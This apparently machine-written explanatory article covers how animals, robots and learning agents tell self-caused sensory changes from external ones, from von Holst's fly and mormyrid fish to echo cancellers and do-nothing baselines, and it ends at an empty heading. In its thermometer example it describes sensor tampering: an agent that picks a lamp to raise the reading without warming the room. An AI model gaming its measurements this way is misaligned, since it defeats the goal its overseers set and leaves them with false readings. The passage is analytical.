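# How an agent can tell the changes it caused from changes in the world

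## Three causes of the same change in an observation

A change in an agent's observations may come from the world, from the agent's own action, or from both at once. A person who turns their head sees the room sweep past, and they would see much the same thing if they sat still while the room turned. Animals and robots face this ambiguity whenever they move, and so do computer programs that learn by acting. Neuroscientists have studied it experimentally since 1950, and psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have since worked on versions of it.

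### Agents, observations and predictions

An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an insect, a person, a heating controller or a program that plays a video game. *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes an agent's situation with three quantities. The state, s, is the condition of the world at one moment, including everything the agent cannot sense. The observation, x, is what the agent's sensors deliver. The action, a, is what the agent does next. State and action together set the probabilities of the next state, written T(s′ | s, a), and the state sets the probabilities of the observation, written O(x | s). A sensor, such as an eye or a thermometer, implements O by turning some part of the state into a reading. The agent has no direct access to s, so it must work out what its action did from the action itself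 and the observations before and after it.

The self-caused change, which biologists call reafference, is the part of the change that the agent's action produced. The externally caused change, or exafference, is the part that would have happened whatever the agent did. Wilkins and Stathis quote an illustration from the German physiologist Erich von Holst. Someone who shakes the branch of a tree feels the movement in the skin and joints of the hand, which is reafference. If they instead rest a hand on a branch that the wind is shaking, they feel the movement through the same receptors, but this is exafference. Nothing in the receptors marks the difference, and someone who shakes a branch on a windy day feels the two mixed together.

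The nervous system can get the missing information from its own motor commands. A corollary discharge is an internal signal, derived from the action command, that carries information about the upcoming movement to sensory areas. Physiologists call outgoing motor signals "efference", so a direct copy of the command is also called an efference copy. The review *A History of Corollary Discharge* (2020) uses "efference copy" more narrowly, for a signal that subtracts predictable input, and uses "corollary discharge" for any motor-related signal that influences sensory processing, whether it cancels, dampens or strengthens the sensation.

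A forward model predicts an agent's next observation from its current one and the action it chose. The agent needs this prediction because it cannot subtract a command to the leg muscles directly from a pattern of light on the eye. It compares the prediction with what its sensors register and attributes any difference to the world. If the model predicts a shift of 10 degrees and the eye registers 13, the agent treats the remaining 3 degrees as external.

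### The fly in the striped cylinder

The experiment behind this scheme comes from von Holst and Mittelstaedt's *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("The Reafference Principle", 1950). Physiologists then mostly reasoned from stimulus to response, as in a reflex. Hoffmann (2018) quotes the passage in which the two researchers instead started from the outgoing command and asked what the central nervous system does with the sensory input that the command has caused. According to *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, they called this "a complete reversal of the usual way of looking at the system".

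In their experiment, a hoverfly, *Eristalis*, walked inside a cylinder lined with vertical black and white stripes. When the cylinder rotated, the fly turned with it. This response, the optomotor reflex, is useful outdoors, where a drifting view usually means that a gust has pushed the insect off its heading. When the cylinder stood still, the fly turned freely in either direction.

When a fly turns right in a still, striped cylinder, it sees the stripes slide left, much as it would if the cylinder had rotated left. Its optomotor reflex ought to turn it back, yet the fly turns freely. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt suggested that a fly unable to tell the two kinds of motion apart would be "immobilized" by its own steering, as Heisenberg and Wolf (1988) put it in *Reafferent control of optomotor yaw torque in Drosophila melanogaster*. The same problem arises in machines. Campbell, Lin and Krapp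 (2025) note in *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies* that a stabilising controller acting alone would compensate for every change it senses, leaving the system unable to change its state.

The nervous system might switch the reflex off during a voluntary turn, or it might leave the reflex running and feed it only the difference between the expected and actual motion of the stripes. Both arrangements produce the same behaviour in an intact fly, so von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees about the long axis of its body. Stripes that used to cross the eyes from right to left now crossed them from left to right. When the fly walked in a still cylinder and started to turn in either direction, it kept circling. If the reflex were off during a turn, the reversal should have made no difference.

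Suppose that an intact fly turns 10 degrees to the right. The stripes move 10 degrees to the left across its eyes, which matches the expected motion. The difference is zero, so the reflex has nothing to correct. When the fly with the rotated head makes the same turn, the stripes appear to move 10 degrees to the right, but the expected motion is still 10 degrees to the left. The difference is now an apparent external motion of 20 degrees to the right. The reflex turns the fly further to the right to follow it, which produces more apparent motion in the same direction, and the fly spins.

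On this reading, the animal spins because it compares its input with an expected signal, which now has the wrong sign for that input. The experiment rules out a reflex that shuts down during voluntary turns, but it does not quite establish that the animal makes this comparison. *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1979) recounts that Mittelstaedt himself pointed out in 1951 that the behaviour needs neither a copy of the command nor feedback from the muscles. A turning drive from inside the animal, simply added to an ordinary reflex, would be enough.

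A little algebra shows how. Let d be the turning speed that the drive alone would produce, g the strength of the reflex and ω the speed at which the fly actually turns. In the intact fly the reflex opposes the turn:

ω = d − gω, so ω = d / (1 + g).

The fly still turns, but more slowly than it would without the reflex. Rotating the head reverses the sign of the feedback, which gives ω = d + gω. If g is less than 1, the fly circles faster than it would from the drive alone. If g is 1 or more, any turning triggers at least as much additional turning, and the speed increases until the muscles reach their limit. So a fly with no expectations would also spin.

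Better evidence came decades later from Heisenberg and Wolf's 1979 experiments on fruit flies. They glued each fly to a meter that recorded its attempts to turn and used the recording to move the scene around it. The flies produced bursts of turning force that lasted about half a second. During a burst, a fly did not respond when the scene moved in the direction that its own turn would produce, but it responded with a fast, vigorous turn when the experimenters moved the scene the other way. This fits the idea that the fly expects its turn to move the scene in a particular direction. If its reflex had been switched off, it would have ignored both movements, and if it had used a plain feedback loop, it would have responded to both.

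The 1988 study gave more direct evidence against a simple feedback loop. Heisenberg and Wolf let flies steer the scene against a slow external disturbance, recorded how the scene moved, and then replayed that movement to the same flies while their steering had no effect. In a simple loop, the same visual input should on average produce the same response, but the response to the replay was 50 percent smaller in one condition and 65 percent smaller in another. The flies distinguished self-caused from external motion in less than a tenth of a second, and they quickly corrected shifts as small as 0.1 degrees against the expected direction.

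Heisenberg and Wolf cite comparable work on houseflies that found no sign of the distinction. The evidence for it in fruit flies has grown stronger, because *Quantitative Predictions Orchestrate Visual Signaling in Drosophila* reports motor-related inputs that silence the predicted response in visual neurons. But Campbell and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the origin of the expected sensor signal in insects is not yet known.

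### A fish's eye and a finger on the eyelid

The American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry reached the same idea in 1950 through experiments on a swellfish. *Corollary discharge across the animal kingdom* (Crapse and Sommer, 2008) describes his paper and the German one as independent and nearly simultaneous. Sperry rotated one of the fish's eyeballs by 180 degrees and covered the other eye with foil. The fish swam in circles, much as the fly had walked in circles. He then removed parts of the nervous system to find what the circling depended on. According to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, the fish kept circling after he removed the organs of balance, the forebrain or the cerebellum. It stopped when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry concluded that signals from the eye meet signals about the intended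 movement there, and he coined the term "corollary discharge" for the movement signals.

Mittelstaedt's objection applies to this experiment too. An ordinary visual reflex that ran through the tectum would also produce circling after the rotation, and the circling would also stop once the tectum was removed. The surgery therefore shows that the loop runs through the tectum, but not that the loop includes an expectation.

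If a person presses gently on the lid of one eye, the visible world seems to move. *Sensory effects of eyepress are due to efference* (Bridgeman and Delgado, 1984) gives the classic explanation, which goes back to the nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz. The finger shifts the eye, so the image slides across the retina. No command has gone to the eye muscles, so the corollary discharge doesn't change, nothing predicts the slide, and the person sees the world move. Ordinary eye movements also shift the image, but the world looks still because a command accompanies them. Conversely, when people with a paralysed eye muscle try to turn the eye, they see the world jump even though the eye hasn't moved.

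The case of the pressed eye is more complicated than this account suggests. Bridgeman and Delgado report that the classic interpretation is backwards in some circumstances, and they trace the effect to the outgoing signals. Both accounts attribute the illusion to a mismatch between the image and the signal about the eye's movement, but they differ on which of the two has changed.

When a person pushes on their own eye with a finger, the world appears to move. The person knows they caused the shift, but it looks external because the predictions that accompany eye movements do not cover pushes from a finger. The push disturbs the eye, which is the sensor, and changes nothing in the room.

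### The sun, the heater and the lamp

A simpler system shows why that last point matters. A room is at 18 degrees, and a thermometer in it reads 18. At each step the sun warms the room by 1 degree. An agent reads the thermometer and can do nothing, switch on a heater that warms the room by 2 degrees, or hold a lamp to the thermometer, which raises the reading by 4 degrees without warming the room.

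| Action | Room after one step | Reading after one step | Change in reading | Self-caused part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 19 | +1 | 0 |
| Heater | 21 | 21 | +3 | 2 |
| Lamp | 19 | 23 | +5 | 4 |

The reading is x = r + b, where r is the temperature of the room and b is the extra warmth that the lamp gives the thermometer. Both r and b are part of the state of the world, but the agent observes only their sum.

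For any rise in the reading, we can ask whether the agent caused it and, if so, whether the agent changed the thing being measured, here the room, or affected only the sensor.

The last column shows whether the agent caused the change. If the agent had done nothing, the reading would have risen by 1 degree, and subtracting this baseline leaves 2 degrees for the heater and 4 for the lamp. An agent with a good forward model would predict these amounts in advance, find 1 degree left over each time and correctly attribute it to the sun, which is all the reafference principle requires of the fly.

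Such an agent could still be unable to tell a warmed room from a warmed thermometer. In both cases, the correct conclusion is that the agent caused the reading to rise by a certain amount. The size of the rise does not help, because a heater twice as powerful would warm the room by 4 degrees and bring the reading to 23, the same as the lamp does. Knowing that a change was external does not help either, because on a bright day the sun might shine directly on the thermometer and raise the reading more than it warms the room.

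Campbell and colleagues write their forward model, which predicts sensor readings, as a product, F = C₂PH. C₂ turns a desired change into a motor command, P describes how the body responds to the command, and H describes how the sensor responds to the body. The prediction is right as long as the product is right, even if the individual terms are wrong. If P is doubled and H is halved, the expected reading stays the same, although the action now has twice the effect on the thing measured. An agent can therefore predict its readings without error and still lack separate estimates of its effects on the world and on its instruments.

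The difference matters to an agent whose job is to warm the room. The heater brings the room to 21 degrees, and the thermometer reads 21. The lamp leaves the room at 19 degrees but makes the thermometer read 23. An agent that chooses actions by the reading will therefore use the lamp and fail to warm the room. This is a case of sensor tampering, in which an action improves the measurement without improving what it measures. To tell the lamp from the heater, the agent needs information that the single thermometer cannot supply, such as knowledge of how the lamp works or a reading from a second thermometer on the far wall. That thermometer, out of the lamp's reach, would show 21 degrees after the heater and 19 after the lamp.

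## Cancelling the predicted effects of one's own actions

To remove the part of a sensor reading that it caused, an agent copies its command, predicts how the command will change the reading, and holds that prediction until the effect arrives. It then subtracts the prediction from the reading and passes on the rest. In the room with the thermometer, subtracting the heater's 2 degrees leaves the 1 degree that came from the sun.

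The agent must predict the timing of its effect as well as the size. Suppose the heater takes one step to warm up. The reading then rises by 1 degree in the first step, from the sun alone, and by 3 degrees in the second, from the sun and the heater together. If the agent subtracts the heater's 2 degrees as soon as it gives the command, it gets remainders of −1 and then 3. It detects a cooling that never happened and then a warming three times too large, even though its forward model predicts the size of the heater's effect correctly.

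A cruder method is to ignore the thermometer while the heater takes effect. The agent then only needs to know when its action will affect the reading, not by how much, but it also misses the one degree that the sun added. Animals use both methods, and one family of fish uses both for the same action.

### One electric pulse in three sensory channels

Mormyrids are African fish with an electric organ at the base of the tail that emits brief pulses. Other mormyrids can identify the sender by the shape of its pulse and judge its state by the intervals between pulses. A mormyrid also senses nearby objects by the way they distort its own pulse, and finds worms and insects by the weak, low-frequency electric fields they give off. Each ability has its own type of receptor and route into the brain. *A History of Corollary Discharge* points out that the fish's own pulse is the signal when it is probing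 its surroundings, but noise when it is sensing other fish or prey.

These fish are unusually convenient to study because a drug that blocks the muscles also silences the electric organ, but the nervous system keeps issuing pulse commands that researchers can record from outside the body. They can then deliver an artificial pulse at any moment after a command, or no pulse. If the command affects the sensory areas even without a pulse, the effect must come from inside the nervous system.

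Bennett and Steinbach used this preparation in 1969 to study the channel for communication. Midbrain neurons responded to artificial pulses unless the pulses arrived in a narrow window shortly after a command. Later researchers traced the blocking to the channel's first station in the brain, where the command activates cells that inhibit the incoming signal. The circuit blocks pulses based only on when they arrive, so the fish also misses any pulse from a neighbour that arrives in the window. The loss should be small, because the window is brief and the fish can still detect the timing of other fish's pulses the rest of the time.

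In the channel that senses objects, the same command instead strengthens the response to input that arrives 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command begins, which helps the fish pick out its own pulse.

Blocking would work badly in the channel that detects prey. The receptors there respond to a single pulse for about 100 milliseconds, in a complicated pattern of rises and falls, and a fish that shut the channel for that long after every pulse would miss much of what its prey gives off. In 1981 the neuroscientist Curtis Bell discovered that the response to the pulse instead shrinks with repetition in the first brain area that receives input from these receptors. He silenced a fish's electric organ, delivered an artificial pulse after each command and recorded from neurons in that area. At first the neurons responded with a long, complex change in firing rate, much as the receptors did, but after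 many repetitions the response was markedly smaller.

Bell then stopped delivering the pulse. Before the training, these neurons had not responded to the command alone. Now they did, and the response looked like an upside-down copy of their original response to the pulse. Physiologists call this learned signal a negative image. It had cancelled the pulse during training, so it showed only once the pulse was gone. It faded as the fish kept issuing commands that no longer had an electrical effect.

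The negative image forms in cells that receive two inputs, one from the receptors and one from thin axons called parallel fibres, which carry the corollary discharge. Sawtell, Kennedy and colleagues found in 2014 that different fibres become active at different delays after the command, so that together they cover the whole of the receptors' long response. Bell and colleagues had shown in 1997 that a fibre's connection weakens if its input comes just before a particular type of spike in the receiving cell, and strengthens if its input comes after the spike. This rule is called anti-Hebbian because it reverses the Hebbian rule, in which an input grows stronger when it helps to fire a cell.

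Suppose the pulse makes a cell fire strongly 30 milliseconds after each command. The fibres active just before that moment lose strength, so the cell receives less excitation at that delay after the next command, and the extra firing shrinks. At delays where the pulse reduces the cell's firing, the fibres gain strength and the dip shrinks. Over many pulses, these changes produce a mirror image of the unwanted response.

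### Keeping the prediction on time

Pulses last about 0.1 milliseconds in some mormyrid species and more than 10 milliseconds in others, so a blocking signal timed for one species would miss the pulse of another. Fukutomi and Carlson found that the blocking comes later in species with long pulses, when it best covers the fish's own pulse. The pulse can also change during a fish's life. In some species a seasonal rise in testosterone lengthens the male's pulse within days, and in some the pulse lengthens with age.

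In a 2026 study described in Neuroscience News' *Single Brain Hub Coordinates Sensory Predictions Across Changing Bodies*, Jarzyna and Carlson looked for where the brain makes these adjustments. They gave testosterone to *Brienomyrus brachyistius* fish and recorded the summed electrical activity of six groups of neurons that link the pulse command to the sensory areas. Testosterone delayed and lengthened the activity of one small group, the mesencephalic command-associated nucleus, and this shifted the activity of everything downstream. The researchers then compared two species of *Campylomormyrus*, one with short pulses and one with long pulses that can lengthen with age. Differences in pulse length, both between and within the species, correlated with differences in the timing of the same nucleus.

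The evidence is strongest for the hormone, because the researchers administered it and measured the result, while the comparisons of age and species are correlations. Summed activity shows where the timing shifts but not what changes inside the cells, which Carlson's laboratory plans to study next.

The nucleus feeds three pathways, which serve communication, the sensing of objects and the rhythm of the pulses, so one adjustment there can retime all three. The prey-detecting channel receives its copy of the command from an earlier stage. It may not need the nucleus, because its parallel fibres carry signals with a range of delays, and learning can shift the timing of the negative image by changing the strength of different fibres.

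### A rule for learning the prediction

Telephone engineers have a similar problem. In a hands-free call, the distant speaker's voice comes out of the loudspeaker, reaches the microphone and would travel back down the line as an echo. An echo canceller predicts the echo from the signal that it sends to the loudspeaker and subtracts the prediction from the microphone signal. The echo depends on the room, so the canceller has to learn the prediction as it goes. The standard rule is:

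w becomes w + m·e·x

Here x is the outgoing signal and w is the current estimate of how strongly it comes back, so the predicted echo is w·x. The error, e, is the microphone signal minus the predicted echo, and m sets the size of each correction to w. If the prediction was too small, e is positive and w rises, while if e is zero, w doesn't change.

Suppose the true echo is 0.8 times the outgoing signal, m is 0.5, x is always 1 and w starts at 0. On the first step the canceller predicts an echo of 0, the error is 0.8, and w rises to 0.4. The next error is 0.4, which brings w to 0.6. The error after that is 0.2, which brings w to 0.7. Each step halves the difference between w and 0.8.

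With x = 1, the error after n steps is 0.8 × (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks for any m between 0 and 2. Setting m to 1 would give the right answer after one step. But a large m makes the estimate fluctuate with noise, so engineers accept slower learning to get a steadier estimate.

A real echo arrives at many delays because the sound bounces off one wall after another. The canceller keeps a separate weight for each delay and applies the same rule to all of them. If the echo takes three steps to return, only the weight for a three-step delay keeps growing, so the canceller learns the echo's timing as well as its size. The parallel fibres give the fish a comparable set of delayed copies. The equation greatly simplifies the fish's rule, which depends on the timing of individual spikes. The signs also differ, because the canceller subtracts its prediction while the fish's cells add a negative one. In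 both cases, the signal left after cancellation determines the next correction.

### Double-talk

The rule does not test where a sound came from. If an outside sound of 0.4 always arrives at the same time as the agent's own sound, the microphone registers 1.2 each time, and the rule adjusts w until the prediction matches that total.

| Step | Estimate w, own echo only | Estimate w, with the outside sound |
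|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Settles at | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Once w reaches 1.2, the subtraction leaves nothing. It removes the outside sound along with the echo, because the agent has learned to treat both as effects of its own action. If the outside sound then stops, the remainder is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, a phantom signal like the upside-down response that Bell recorded.

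The pulse that Bell's fish learned to cancel came from laboratory equipment. The fish's command triggered the equipment, so the fish was right to treat the pulse as an effect of the command. But the learning rule would have produced the same changes if the pulse had come from a neighbour that always happened to discharge at that moment. Singla and colleagues found something similar in mice in 2017, when they repeatedly played a sound as the animals licked. Neurons in the first auditory station of the brain came to respond less to sounds that coincided with licking, although they still responded to other sounds while the mouse licked. The timing might have come from the sensation of licking rather than from a copy of the command.

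An outside sound does much less harm if it comes and goes independently of the agent's own. If v is the outside sound, the estimate settles on average at

0.8 + (average of v·x) / (average of x²).

Sound waves swing above and below zero, and one person's voice has no fixed relation to another's, so v·x averages roughly zero over a long conversation, but it may not over a short stretch. For example, when m is 0.5, a single outside sound of 0.4 moves a correct estimate from 0.8 to 1.0.

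Engineers call it double-talk when someone near the microphone speaks while the loudspeaker is playing. An echo canceller then pauses its learning but keeps subtracting the predicted echo. With w held at 0.8, a microphone signal of 1.2 leaves 0.4, which is the outside sound. To trigger the pause, a simple detector compares the microphone level with the recent loudspeaker level. If engineers expect the echo never to exceed the outgoing signal, they can set the limit at 1.0, and a reading of 1.2 will pause the learning.

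Pausing protects an estimate that the canceller formed while the loudspeaker was playing alone. An agent whose own sound never occurs without the other one would pause every time and never learn. The detector can also be wrong. If someone turns up the loudspeaker so that the true echo rises to 1.2, the microphone gives the same reading as before, but now the canceller ought to learn. As long as x stays at 1, the readings are the same in both cases. If x is 2, the louder echo gives 2.4, whereas the old echo with the outside sound gives 2.0. If x is 0, the readings are 0 and 0.4.

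### Head movements that match their commands

The vestibular organs in the inner ear register head motion, and their nerve fibres respond the same way whether a monkey turns its own head or someone else turns it. These fibres lead to the vestibular nuclei in the brainstem, where one group of neurons that helps control posture responds much more weakly when the monkey turns its own head than when someone else turns it.

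*A History of Corollary Discharge* recounts experiments that did not support the simplest explanation, that a copy of the neck command inhibits these neurons. When researchers held a monkey's head still and the monkey tried to turn it, the neck muscles pushed against the restraint but the neurons' firing did not change. Trying to turn the head also did not weaken the neurons' response when a turntable rotated the whole animal.

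In 2004 Roy and Cullen proposed that the inhibition switches on only when sensors in the neck register the movement that the command should have produced. To test this, they let monkeys turn their heads freely while a turntable rotated their bodies the other way. The neck turned as intended, but the head moved much less than usual relative to the room, so the inner ear had little motion to detect. The neurons fired below their resting rate. As with Bell's fish, removing most of the input exposed the signal that normally cancels it. Roy and Cullen recorded only eight neurons in this condition, but all eight showed the effect.

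Cancelling the expected motion only when it matches the sensed motion keeps the brain from mistaking a blocked movement for an external one. Suppose a monkey tries to turn its head at 30 degrees per second and something blocks it. If the brain subtracted the expected motion anyway, the result would be −30 degrees per second, as if something had turned the head the other way, and the posture reflexes would respond to a disturbance that never occurred. People with a paralysed eye muscle make a similar mistake when they try to move the eye and see the world jump.

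Zobeiri and Cullen (2024), in *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information*, looked for the source of the cancelling signal. They recorded from 63 Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellum's cortex, in two macaques. On average, the cells responded over 80 percent less to active head turns than to similar passive ones. On a small number of trials, a brake unexpectedly held the head still just before the monkey tried to turn it. Most of the cells tested still changed their firing, on average about 20 milliseconds before the attempted movement, which is too early for sensory feedback to have caused the change. The sum of a cell's responses during a blocked attempt and a passive turn predicted its response to an active turn fairly well.

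Purkinje cells inhibit the neurons they connect to, so weaker responses from them ought to leave those neurons freer to respond. Zobeiri and Cullen explain how these cells could still be the source by the combined effect of many cells, about 40 percent of which reverse the direction of their response during active turns. Suppose two cells inhibit the same neuron. In a passive turn, one raises its firing rate by 4 units and the other lowers its rate by 4, so they have no net effect. In an active turn, the first raises its rate by 2 and the second reverses and raises its rate by 1, so together they add 3 units of inhibition. If the second cell had lowered its rate by 1 instead, the pair would have added only 1 unit.

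In Zobeiri and Cullen's model, about 40 cells with mixed responses could reproduce the observed cancellation, but more than 200 would have been needed if none of them reversed. The smaller number is close to the number of Purkinje cells that connect to each target neuron. With the right weights, the motor signals also cancelled one another when the head could not move, which fits the target neurons' silence during blocked attempts. But Zobeiri and Cullen chose the weights to fit the recordings, so the model shows that the cells could supply the signal, and we still don't know whether the brain combines their responses in this way.

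The monkey's prediction also adapts. Brooks and colleagues reported in 2015 that when they put a load on a monkey's head movements, so that a familiar command had a new effect, neurons deep in the cerebellum changed their responses gradually over trials as the animal's behaviour changed.

*A unified internal model theory to resolve the paradox* interprets recordings of this kind differently. It models the brain as a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter works by the equation

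new estimate = prediction + K × (observation − prediction),

where K sets how far to trust the observation. If the prediction takes motor commands into account, an active turn leaves little difference in the brackets and a passive turn leaves a lot. The simulated errors and feedback signals matched the activity that researchers had measured in both conditions. On this view, the weak response to active turns is a by-product of estimating how the body is moving, and the same internal model handles active and passive motion. The predicted part of the motion also stays in the estimate. This matters because a monkey that turns its own head still needs to know which way it is facing.

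### The second of two eye movements

The eye-movement system also uses a copy of the command to keep track of eye position. Sommer and Wurtz (2002), in *A pathway in primate brain for internal monitoring of movements*, found that neurons in a pathway from the brainstem to the frontal cortex encode upcoming saccades, the quick jumps that the eyes make from one point to another. The pathway starts in the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that helps trigger saccades, and passes through the thalamus to the frontal eye field.

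The double-step test shows what the pathway does. A monkey looks straight ahead in the dark. One light flashes 10 degrees to the right, then a second flashes 10 degrees above the first, and both are gone before the monkey moves its eyes. It has to look at the two places in turn. The second light was 10 degrees to the right and 10 degrees up from where the monkey was looking when it flashed, but after the first saccade the correct movement is 10 degrees straight up. A monkey that had lost track of its first saccade would look right and up, landing 10 degrees too far to the right.

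Sommer and Wurtz (2004), in *What the brain stem tells the frontal cortex. II*, gave monkeys this test after inactivating the relay in the thalamus with the drug muscimol. The monkeys were worse at the second saccade because they had trouble taking account of the movement they had just made. The problem was not a general difficulty in seeing targets or moving the eyes, since inactivating the pathway in the 2002 experiments had impaired sequences of saccades but left single ones intact.

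The same signal also affects vision before the eyes move. Each visual neuron responds to light in a particular region of the visual field, called its receptive field. In 1992 Duhamel and colleagues studied neurons in the parietal cortex of macaques that normally respond about 70 milliseconds after a light appears in their receptive fields. When a saccade was about to bring a light into the receptive field, the neurons began to fire about 80 milliseconds before the eyes moved. Neurons in the frontal eye field make a similar shift, and Sommer and Wurtz found that interrupting the signal from the thalamus impairs it. The shift therefore depends on a corollary discharge that specifies where the eyes are about to go, not only that they are about to move.

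### Specific prediction or general damping

A weak response to one's own actions could mean that the brain predicts their effects and subtracts them, or only that it weakens all sensory signals during movement. Suppose a monkey turns its head at 40 degrees per second while a turntable rotates it at 20 degrees per second in the same direction. Weakening every signal by 70 percent would leave 12 degrees per second of the active motion and 6 of the passive motion. Subtracting an accurate prediction would remove all of the active motion and leave the full 20 degrees per second of passive motion.

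Zobeiri and Cullen tested this by rotating monkeys on a turntable while the animals turned their heads voluntarily. They estimated how strongly each Purkinje cell responded to the passive rotation and to the active head movement. The cells responded to the passive rotation about as strongly as they did to passive motion alone, but their response to the active movement stayed low. General damping therefore can't explain the low response in these neurons.

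Damping vestibular signals in the sensory fibres of the inner ear would impair the reflex that turns the eyes to keep the gaze steady, because this reflex needs an accurate account of head motion, whoever caused it. Posture reflexes in the neck, by contrast, would oppose a voluntary turn if they received the same signal. The cancellation therefore has to happen after the pathways to the two kinds of reflex separate.

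Other animals do use damping. A male field cricket's song exceeds 100 decibels at its source, and his ears are on his front legs. Poulet and Hedwig removed one forewing from singing crickets, so they made the movements of singing silently. Their auditory neurons were still inhibited in time with the wing movements, even after the researchers cut the nerves that could have carried sensations from the wings. The inhibition could not have depended on a match between expected and actual sound, because there was no sound. The researchers later identified a single neuron that delivers the inhibition. When they inactivated it, the inhibition during singing disappeared.

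Damping, the cricket's solution, protects auditory neurons in advance, which subtraction cannot do. A very loud sound can leave the neurons less sensitive for some time, and by then it is too late to subtract anything. The dogfish applies the same protection earlier in the sensory pathway, at the cells along its body that sense water flow. Nerve fibres inhibit these cells when the fish swims, but are inactive when an experimenter moves it.

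Sensory feedback can also suppress a response without a motor command. In crayfish, some visual neurons stop responding to moving objects both when the animal moves its eyes and when an experimenter moves them. The second case involves no motor command, so at least that suppression must come from the sensation of movement. Studies of human touch face a similar problem, because moving can weaken the feeling of external touches as well as those a person causes.

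### Robots that cope without predicting

An agent may also be able to manage its own interference by changing how it moves. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli*, tested this with a simulated robot that had two wheels and two light sensors and had to approach a lamp. In the main experiments, each sensor's reading was an equal mixture of the light reaching it and interference from the motor on the same side:

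reading = 0.5 × light + 0.5 × interference.

The interference simply added to the light and never swamped it, so a controller that could predict the interference could subtract it perfectly. The controller was a small neural network that could, in principle, make that prediction. Garner and Egbert first evolved networks that could reach the lamp without interference. To do this, they repeatedly compared two networks and replaced the worse one with an altered copy of the better one. They then added one of three kinds of interference and let evolution continue.

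The first kind appeared only when a motor ran at more than half power. In the best network, the left motor never went above 42 percent of full power, so the left sensor stayed clear. This limited the robot's speed, which the scoring rewarded, whereas a robot that predicted and subtracted the effect could have driven at full speed. In some runs the robot circled the lamp with its left sensor facing the light. The right motor ran fast and flooded the right sensor, which faced away and wasn't needed.

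The second kind of interference grew with the square of the motor's power, so the robot could not avoid it while moving. The best network made the right motor surge just when the lamp came into the right sensor's view, so the interference arrived with the light and strengthened the robot's reaction to it.

In the third case, the interference rose and fell faster as the motor worked harder. The robot kept its motors running fast and passed the lamp more slowly, so the interference fluctuated much faster than the light changed. The sensor neurons could then respond to the slower changes in light despite the interference.

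Some of these robots came to depend on the interference. When Garner and Egbert removed it from the robot that had evolved with the second kind, the robot approached the lamp from only 2 of 12 starting positions. A circuit that perfectly cancelled the interference would therefore have made that robot perform worse.

The experiments show that an agent can cope with self-caused input without a forward model, at least in a simple world with one stationary lamp. They provide less evidence about how often evolution would favour prediction. Each population began with networks that already drove successfully, and small changes to that behaviour may have been easier to evolve than a new predictive circuit. Garner and Egbert grant that an agent may need an internal model to tell identical inputs apart. Their robots could often avoid that situation by changing the inputs, and the task rewarded them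 only for getting close to the lamp. A robot that had to decide whether a flash came from the lamp or from its own motor would face a harder problem, especially if it could not choose how to move before deciding.

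## Learning one's own effects from mixed experience

An agent usually has to learn the forward model of its own effects while the world is also changing. If it trains the model on everything that follows an action, the model also learns whatever is predictable about gravity, traffic and weather, and includes it in the prediction for that action.

Suppose the agent in the room with the thermometer has only used the heater in sunshine. Its model predicts a rise of 3 degrees, so on the next sunny step the prediction error is zero. If the agent attributes only this error to the outside world, it concludes that the sun did nothing. The error measures how far the world departed from its usual behaviour rather than how much the world contributed.

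An echo canceller can mistake an outside sound for an effect of its own output when the two keep coinciding. Sunshine and gravity cause this kind of mistake more readily because they always act in the same direction. Wilkins and Stathis cite a two-legged robot that Schröder-Schetelig and colleagues built in 2010. It learned its forward model while walking on flat ground, and on slopes it successfully used the prediction error, which it treated as external, to keep its balance. But the model included the effects of gravity as if the robot's own steps produced them. Wilkins and Stathis point out that the robot would fail on Mars, where the same steps have different consequences.

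### Comparing each action with doing nothing

Their solution is to model the external change explicitly. The self-caused effect of action a, given the current observation x, is

δ(a | x) = E[X′(a) | x] − E[X′(∅) | x].

X′(a) is the observation that would follow if the agent took action a, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and E is the average over everything that might happen next. The second term is the do-nothing baseline. In the room, subtracting the baseline change in the reading gives an effect of 3 − 1 = 2 degrees for the heater and 5 − 1 = 4 degrees for the lamp.

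The agent cannot both act and refrain from acting at the same moment, so it never observes both the outcome of its action and the baseline, which is what would have happened without it. It has to learn the baseline from other occasions when it saw something similar and did nothing.

The formula depends on x because the same action can have different effects in different situations. Wilkins and Stathis consider an agent that tries to step into the next space, which may be occupied. If the space is free 70 percent of the time, the average effect is 0.7 of a step, although no single attempt has that effect. Given what the agent sees, the effect is one step if the space is free and none if it is occupied.

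To estimate the two terms, Wilkins and Stathis train one neural network, f, that takes an observation and an action and predicts the change in the observation. Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent observes x, takes an action a and observes x′. The actual change is x′ − x.
2. The network computes f(x, ∅), its estimate of the external change.
3. It computes f(x, a) and subtracts f(x, ∅), which gives its estimate of the self-caused change.
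4. The algorithm adds the two estimates, compares the sum with the actual change and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error.

The sum in the last step is f(x, a) − f(x, ∅) + f(x, ∅), which equals f(x, a). The training error is therefore the same as for an ordinary model that predicts the whole change, and it does not depend on whether the separation is correct. The separation comes from running the network a second time with the null action, so its accuracy depends on what the network has learned from the steps on which the agent did nothing. An agent that always runs the heater can learn to predict a rise of 3 perfectly and still have no basis for f(x, ∅). If the network happens to output 0 for f(x, ∅), the agent attributes the whole rise to the heater, including the part caused by the sun.

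Statisticians use the term "positivity" for the requirement that every action, including doing nothing, has some chance of occurring in each situation. Agents often have to guess where they lack this experience. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) estimated a do-nothing baseline from an agent's own idle steps and assumed that nothing would change in any situation where it had not yet idled. This worked about as well as an exact baseline in their small grid worlds, but in a sunny room the same assumption would give the heater an effect of 3.

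### Poles, chickens and a turning platform

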